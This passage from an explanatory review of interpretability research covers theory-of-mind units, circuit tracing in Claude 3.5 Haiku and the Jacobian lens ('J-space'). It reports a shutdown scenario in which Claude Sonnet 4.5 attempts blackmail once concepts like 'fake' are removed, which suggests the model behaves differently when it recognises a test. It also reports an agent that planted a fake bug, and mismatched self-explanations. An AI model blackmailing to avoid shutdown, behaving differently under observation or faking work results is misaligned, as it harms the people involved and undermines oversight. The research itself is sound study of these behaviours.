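They then applied AlKhamissi and colleagues' method to 20 of the models, using many more stories, and disabled the units most selective for theory of mind, up to 1% of all units. Scores fell on both the theory of mind and pragmatics tests but did not reliably drop on the language tests.

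However, most of the damage was not specific to these units. On the scale of the researchers' statistical analysis, removing them lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, only 0.06 more than removing the same number of the least selective units. Pragmatics performance fell by 0.30, only 0.07 more than in the same comparison. The researchers also could not confirm that pragmatics suffered more than general language ability. One set of units, chosen using stories about irony and deceit, did not show the expected effect, even though those stories should have been closest to pragmatics. The researchers describe their evidence as suggestive.

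In a further test, removing some of the same units did similar damage to entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are and what state they are in. This fits with Sahin and colleagues' finding, since keeping track of a moved truck is also entity tracking.

The two studies conflict less directly than their titles suggest, because they searched for partly different things and a model could contain both. Sahin and colleagues searched for what beliefs and photographs share, while the social study searched partly for what sets them apart. One of the story sets it used to choose its units contrasted false beliefs with outdated photographs, among other things. Units that respond equally to both, as the divergence heads seem to, would tend not to stand out.

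### More characters and more than two answers

Nearly all these experiments offer the model two candidate answers, so it is hard to tell different mechanisms apart. With only an old and a new location, a signal that directs attention to a particular place looks much like a general bias towards older information. Sahin and colleagues therefore recommend testing three or more locations, or two characters with different beliefs.

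Asking about two characters in each story would be especially useful because, in Rivière and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 tended to attribute to Marta an outdated belief about where the wine was, even though she had moved it herself. A signal that indicates only that someone's belief is out of date, and not whose, would produce this mistake. Sahin and colleagues asked about one character per story, so their experiments could not have revealed such a signal. Prakash and colleagues found labels that keep two characters apart, but because each story had only two, they could not determine exactly what the visibility lookback retrieves.

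Real situations also involve more than one change. A character might see an object moved and later hear, wrongly, that it is back in its old place. Nobody has tested whether the divergence heads can follow such a sequence, or whether they matter in the stories that ExploreToM generates, where models fail much more often. Steele and colleagues have a preliminary result on beliefs about beliefs from one model with 14 billion parameters, which reused the same value slot but had a separate router for the nested belief.

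Research on realistic dialogue has so far given less precise answers. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, studied negotiations in which two people divide up food, water and firewood. They inserted activations from one copy of a model into another and asked the second copy what each negotiator believed, wanted and intended. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, activations from the first few layers generally worked best, which seems to conflict with the finding that characters' beliefs appear in the middle layers. But activations in the first layers still contain much of the original wording, so the second copy could have read the dialogue from them and worked out the beliefs itself, as an overly powerful probe would.

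Most of the models in this research have between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and the researchers measured the answers they gave immediately, without written reasoning. The research therefore does not cover the strongest current systems as people normally use them. When Claude reasoned that Adu would look for his flower on the chest, although the flower was in plain view on a suitcase, it may have relied on something like a divergence signal that did not account for what Adu could see when he entered the room. Testing this would require access to Claude's parameters, which outside researchers do not have.

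## Unspoken reasoning steps traced inside the model

Anthropic's researchers have access to Claude's parameters, and they have traced how Claude reaches some answers when it writes out no reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024.

### A capital, a rhyme and a sum

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active units is hard to interpret. The researchers trained a second network to do roughly the same work as the model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For each prompt, they graph which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. Because the graph describes the second network rather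 than Claude, the researchers check it by changing the corresponding features in Claude.

Claude completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The researchers found signs of a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips the state, but also a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using the same prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain.

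Claude also planned ahead when writing poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, so the model was considering rhymes before it reached the last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the middle of the line changed too, so that it led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed the others or because the model doesn't always plan.

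To add 36 and 59, Claude used two routes at once. One estimated the sum as "near 92". The other used only the last digits and the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features active.

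The explanation described a correct way to get 95, but not the way Claude had used. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn to add and to explain addition. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever parameter changes make its answers more accurate, and nothing in this process requires its explanation to match its method.

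These examples are successes that the researchers chose to present. The method gave them a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It also takes attention patterns as given, so it can miss a step that works by changing where attention goes. It missed such a step when they studied how Claude finds the opposite of "small". The examples show that these mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how often the model uses them.

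### Variables for patterns, rules of thumb for sums

The dispute over analogies did not settle whether a model that completes abstract patterns has a general method for doing it. In 2025 Yukang Yang and colleagues, including Taylor Webb, looked inside Llama-3-70B while it completed patterns made of arbitrary tokens. In the pattern ABA, for instance, the third item repeats the first, so after "lamp, river, lamp", a line that begins "spoon, cloud" should continue with "spoon".

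They found three groups of attention heads at successive depths. Heads in the earlier layers turn tokens into variables, marking "spoon" as an A and "cloud" as a B based on how the items relate. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which variable comes next. Heads in the later layers then retrieve the token that this variable stands for. The last step resembles the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in belief stories, where the model also retrieves first a label and then the word.

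This is good evidence against the idea that models complete such patterns only by recalling similar text, because the same variables work for any tokens. It doesn't settle the dispute, because ABA involves only sameness and difference, while the letter problems that Hodel and West used also require moving a certain number of steps along an invented alphabet. The mechanism may help explain one of the failures that Lewis and Mitchell reported. Heads that predict the next variable from what came before are well suited to a digit matrix with its last cell blank, but much less so to one with a blank in the middle. Outside researchers cannot look inside GPT-4 to check whether this caused its errors.

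In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found, in several open models, the collection of small arithmetic rules that van Duijn and colleagues describe. Each rule belonged to an individual unit, which responded to a pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fitted it. One rule rarely identifies the answer, but many together often do.

A narrow rule can be useful in many places. Claude's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes are counted from 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995, the year Claude predicted. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So a model can use variables for one task and a collection of narrow rules for another, and those rules can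 also apply to problems that a tester wouldn't recognise as arithmetic.

### A lens for words the model is ready to say

Drawing these graphs takes a second network and a lot of interpretation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a less demanding tool, the Jacobian lens, and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For any point in the model's processing, the lens lists the words that the activations there make the model more likely to say, either next or later.

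A slight change to the activations at one layer also changes the activations at the last layer, both for the same token and for later ones. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how much each number at the last layer moves when each number at the earlier layer changes a little. The researchers averaged these tables over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

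Here h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ for token t, h_final,t′ is the vector at the last layer for the same or a later token t′, and E stands for the average. To read an activation vector h, they compute

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model itself ends with the same operations, so the lens only replaces the layers in between with one average table. The calculation also gives each word its own direction at each layer. Pushing the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point.

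Averaging over 1,000 texts cancels out most effects that are specific to one text. For example, in a quiz where the answer happens to be "spider", many changes unrelated to spiders could make that word more likely.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats middle-layer activations as if they were already in the format of the last layer. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws".

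In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and mainly show the next word in the last few. In between, they often show concepts that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. About 25 word directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean what a small number of these directions can represent together. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

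### What the model can report and use

The lens's directions affect what the model says, as expected from how the researchers built the lens. The directions matter more if the model also uses them in reasoning it does not put into words.

The simplest experiments concern what Claude says. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before Claude answered "Soccer". The researchers then measured how far the activations pointed along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and exchanged the two amounts, and Claude answered "Rugby" instead. Claude could also usually name a concept that the researchers had injected while it read the question, as in Lindsey's earlier experiments.

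Instructions could change what appeared in the readouts. Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", although Claude wrote only the sentence. When the extra task was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Like people told not to think of a white bear, Claude had trouble ignoring a concept when told to. The concept appeared less often than when Claude was told to think about it, but more often than when the instructions didn't mention it.

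The next experiments test whether the model uses such concepts to work out an answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal. The lens showed "spider", and replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a couplet about a soldier who marched into the night, Claude planned to end with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

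Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the expected new answer rank first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "ant" might have worked only because it already partly encoded "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number.

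The model might still represent a concept equally well somewhere else. To test this, the researchers obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that were about the concept or implied it. They split each vector into the part that a few word directions could reproduce and the rest. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the vectors for the naming task and 10–15% for the two-step questions. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect.

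| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The third row shows that the larger part of the vector, which lies outside the J-space, has some effect on reasoning. Most of this effect disappears in the last row, so this part seems to have worked mainly by causing later layers to put the concept back into the J-space. This is stronger evidence than a successful swap alone because it compares two representations of the same concept.

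Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example of one concept serving several purposes. Swapping the concept "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to match. Swaps were less reliable across the full set of tests, which covered countries, months, animals and number words. They put the right new answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and number words did poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may not match how the model represents them.

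### Why fluent speech survives

If all of Claude's knowledge of a passage went through the J-space, changing that knowledge there should affect every task. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with passages whose language was obvious but never named. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens and left the passage's tokens unchanged.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
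|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence does not show that the model was using it. The passage was available every time, and the model evidently continued it using other information about the language, which the swap did not change.

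Sometimes information doesn't appear in the lens readouts until Claude needs it to answer a question. Claude can continue a text and break each line at about the right width, which requires keeping track of how many characters the line has. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from F to S.

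The researchers propose that a well-practised skill can have its own route through the network. Breaking lines always uses the character count in the same way, so the parts that compute the count and the parts that use it can share any format that works. Answering a question could involve using the count in almost any way, so the model needs a format that many parts can read. In support of this, the small networks in the middle layers amplified word directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best passed these directions from one token to another cut reports of injected concepts from 54% to 9% of trials, but changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions.

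A broader test removed the ten strongest word directions at each token across a range of layers. It spared words the model was likely to say next, to avoid simply blocking its answer. The strongest version reduced performance on two-step questions to almost zero, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exams, judging whether a review was positive, or finding an answer in a given text. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

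Simple recall was only partly preserved. Scores on multiple-choice questions of fact barely changed, but answers to open trivia questions also fell below the smaller model's level. The difference between recognising a correct fact and producing one may therefore matter as much as the difference between simple and complex thinking. The model kept much more of its ability to solve school mathematics problems when it could write out its working. It seems to use the written steps for work it would otherwise have to do internally, as with the harder problems that Lanham and colleagues studied.

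Gurnee and colleagues suggest that tasks which do not need the J-space could be called automatic by definition. The claim that automatic tasks survive its removal would then be circular. They also acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. Until someone can, "flexible" and "automatic" are useful mainly as labels for the results.

### When a model recognises a test

The lens can also reveal judgements that a model has not expressed. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The readouts from early in the prompt included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

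This suggests that recognising the scenario as a test affected the model's behaviour. However, Claude reasoned in writing before it acted, and removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word. The behaviour might therefore have changed because the written reasoning changed, and not directly because the concept was missing. Either way, anyone who gives a model a familiar false-belief story should consider whether it recognises the story as a test and answers differently as a result.

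### Comparisons with the human mind

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that mostly run without awareness. People become aware of information when it enters a small shared workspace, where all these processes can use it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, consider the J-space a landmark finding. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they argue that the J-space makes information widely available in the way the theory requires. They also see early signs of self-monitoring, the other property they look for.

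The evidence for self-monitoring is much weaker. When Claude failed to keep a forbidden concept out of its J-space, "damn" often appeared there too, in 82% of trials compared with 30% in the base model. But Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the failure caused "damn" to appear, and the instruction to avoid the concept might have been enough.

Dehaene and Naccache discussed the study with the researchers, and their questions led to new experiments. They asked whether a concept enters the J-space abruptly, as a faint image seems to enter human awareness. The researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

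Another experiment used a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. In one task Claude had to name the country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the first task, but in the second Claude wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Removing it from later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Claude seems to need the concept in the earlier layers to hold back the obvious answer. False-belief tasks also require holding back an obvious answer, but this experiment did not involve anyone's beliefs.

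The comparison has limits. Dehaene and Naccache note that the human workspace depends on signals that circulate in the brain, whereas activations in a standard language model pass through the layers once for each token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. Removing part of the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, but it did the same to Claude's descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The effect therefore applies to language about experience in general and is not evidence that Claude was reporting its own experiences.

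### Repeating the experiments on open models

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran the experiments on three open models. When they gave Qwen3.6-27B, which has an ordinary design, the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", its middle layers contained a readable trace of "Italy", an unspoken step toward the answer. The other two models, Ouro and Huginn, which pass activations through the same layers several times, also contained readable concepts that the researchers could change to alter the answer.

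The details varied a lot between models. Huginn put concepts it had computed itself into words in 98% of cases, but in 97 attempts it never named a concept that the researchers had injected. Testing only injected concepts would have wrongly suggested that it could not put its internal states into words at all.

Wang and Reid also found that the lens can miss concepts. When they aimed it at Ouro's final output, it showed only punctuation for the first three of the model's four passes. Lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed relevant words from the second pass on. An unreadable result is thus weak evidence that a layer contains no concepts, including in the first third of Claude's layers. Two of their results disappeared when they listed the active concepts more carefully. They also saw no effect when they removed one direction, but did when they removed ten.

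*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of such work. The lens makes false confidence easy because a readout of familiar words looks like a thought. It can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. A list containing "Sally", "table" and "couch" would be equally consistent with a model that represents Sally as believing the sandwich is on the table and with one that represents only the two places where the sandwich has been.

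### Descriptions in whole sentences

A natural language autoencoder, another method from 2026, could express that difference, because it describes activations in sentences. One part turns an activation vector into text, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the text alone. If the reconstruction is close, the text must carry information about the vector. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can describe relationships that their lens cannot, but need much more compute to run and may produce made-up details.

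A description can produce a close reconstruction even if some of its statements are false. Suppose the description reads "Sally thinks the sandwich is on the table, and the narrator is a child." The first half might carry all the useful information, while the second might be a harmless invention. A researcher could delete each half in turn and see whether the reconstruction gets worse.

A phrase that helps the reconstruction may still not mean what it appears to mean. The two parts learn together, so they could come to use "child" as a code for something unrelated, such as short sentences. One way to detect this would be to reword the description while keeping its meaning. If the reconstruction gets worse, it depended on the particular words. Lanham and colleagues similarly reworded chains of thought to look for hidden information.

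The strongest check would be to change "table" to "couch" in the description, reconstruct the vector from the edited description, and put the result back into the model. If the original description correctly identified Sally's belief, this should change only the model's answer about where she will look. Agreement with the Jacobian lens would be weaker evidence, because both methods translate activations into words and could make some of the same mistakes.

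### The part tied to words and the rest

If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for speech, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it behaves there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted unfinished tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained the model only on replies that reflected ethical principles. They then tested it on tasks without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on a bug hunt in which an AI agent had found nothing and planted a fake bug. The model's average dishonesty score, where 1 is fully dishonest, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

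Removing the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22 and did not affect the original model. In a second test, which assigned the model roles with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such directions raised it only to 0.23 and also made the original model more deceptive. Training what the model says therefore changed its behaviour partly through the J-space, and in the second test probably in other ways too.

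Gurnee and colleagues suggest that word-like representations have this role because a language model can act only by producing tokens. Its input is also mostly text, so words may be the simplest format for connecting input to output. If this is right, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace. But the lens was designed to find words, so it cannot show whether Claude already has a shared format of another kind.

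Much of the processing has no such connection to words. More than 90% of the variation in Claude's activations lies outside the J-space, including much of the information about grammar and text layout. Claude needs this processing to write a fluent sentence or end a line in the right place.

The difference also affects what researchers can learn by asking a model. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the result of each step (21, then 42, then 49), which a model may be able to report. It did not show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that Claude's mistaken account of 36 + 59 may reflect a similar gap between what it can report and how it works, but say there is not yet enough evidence for this.
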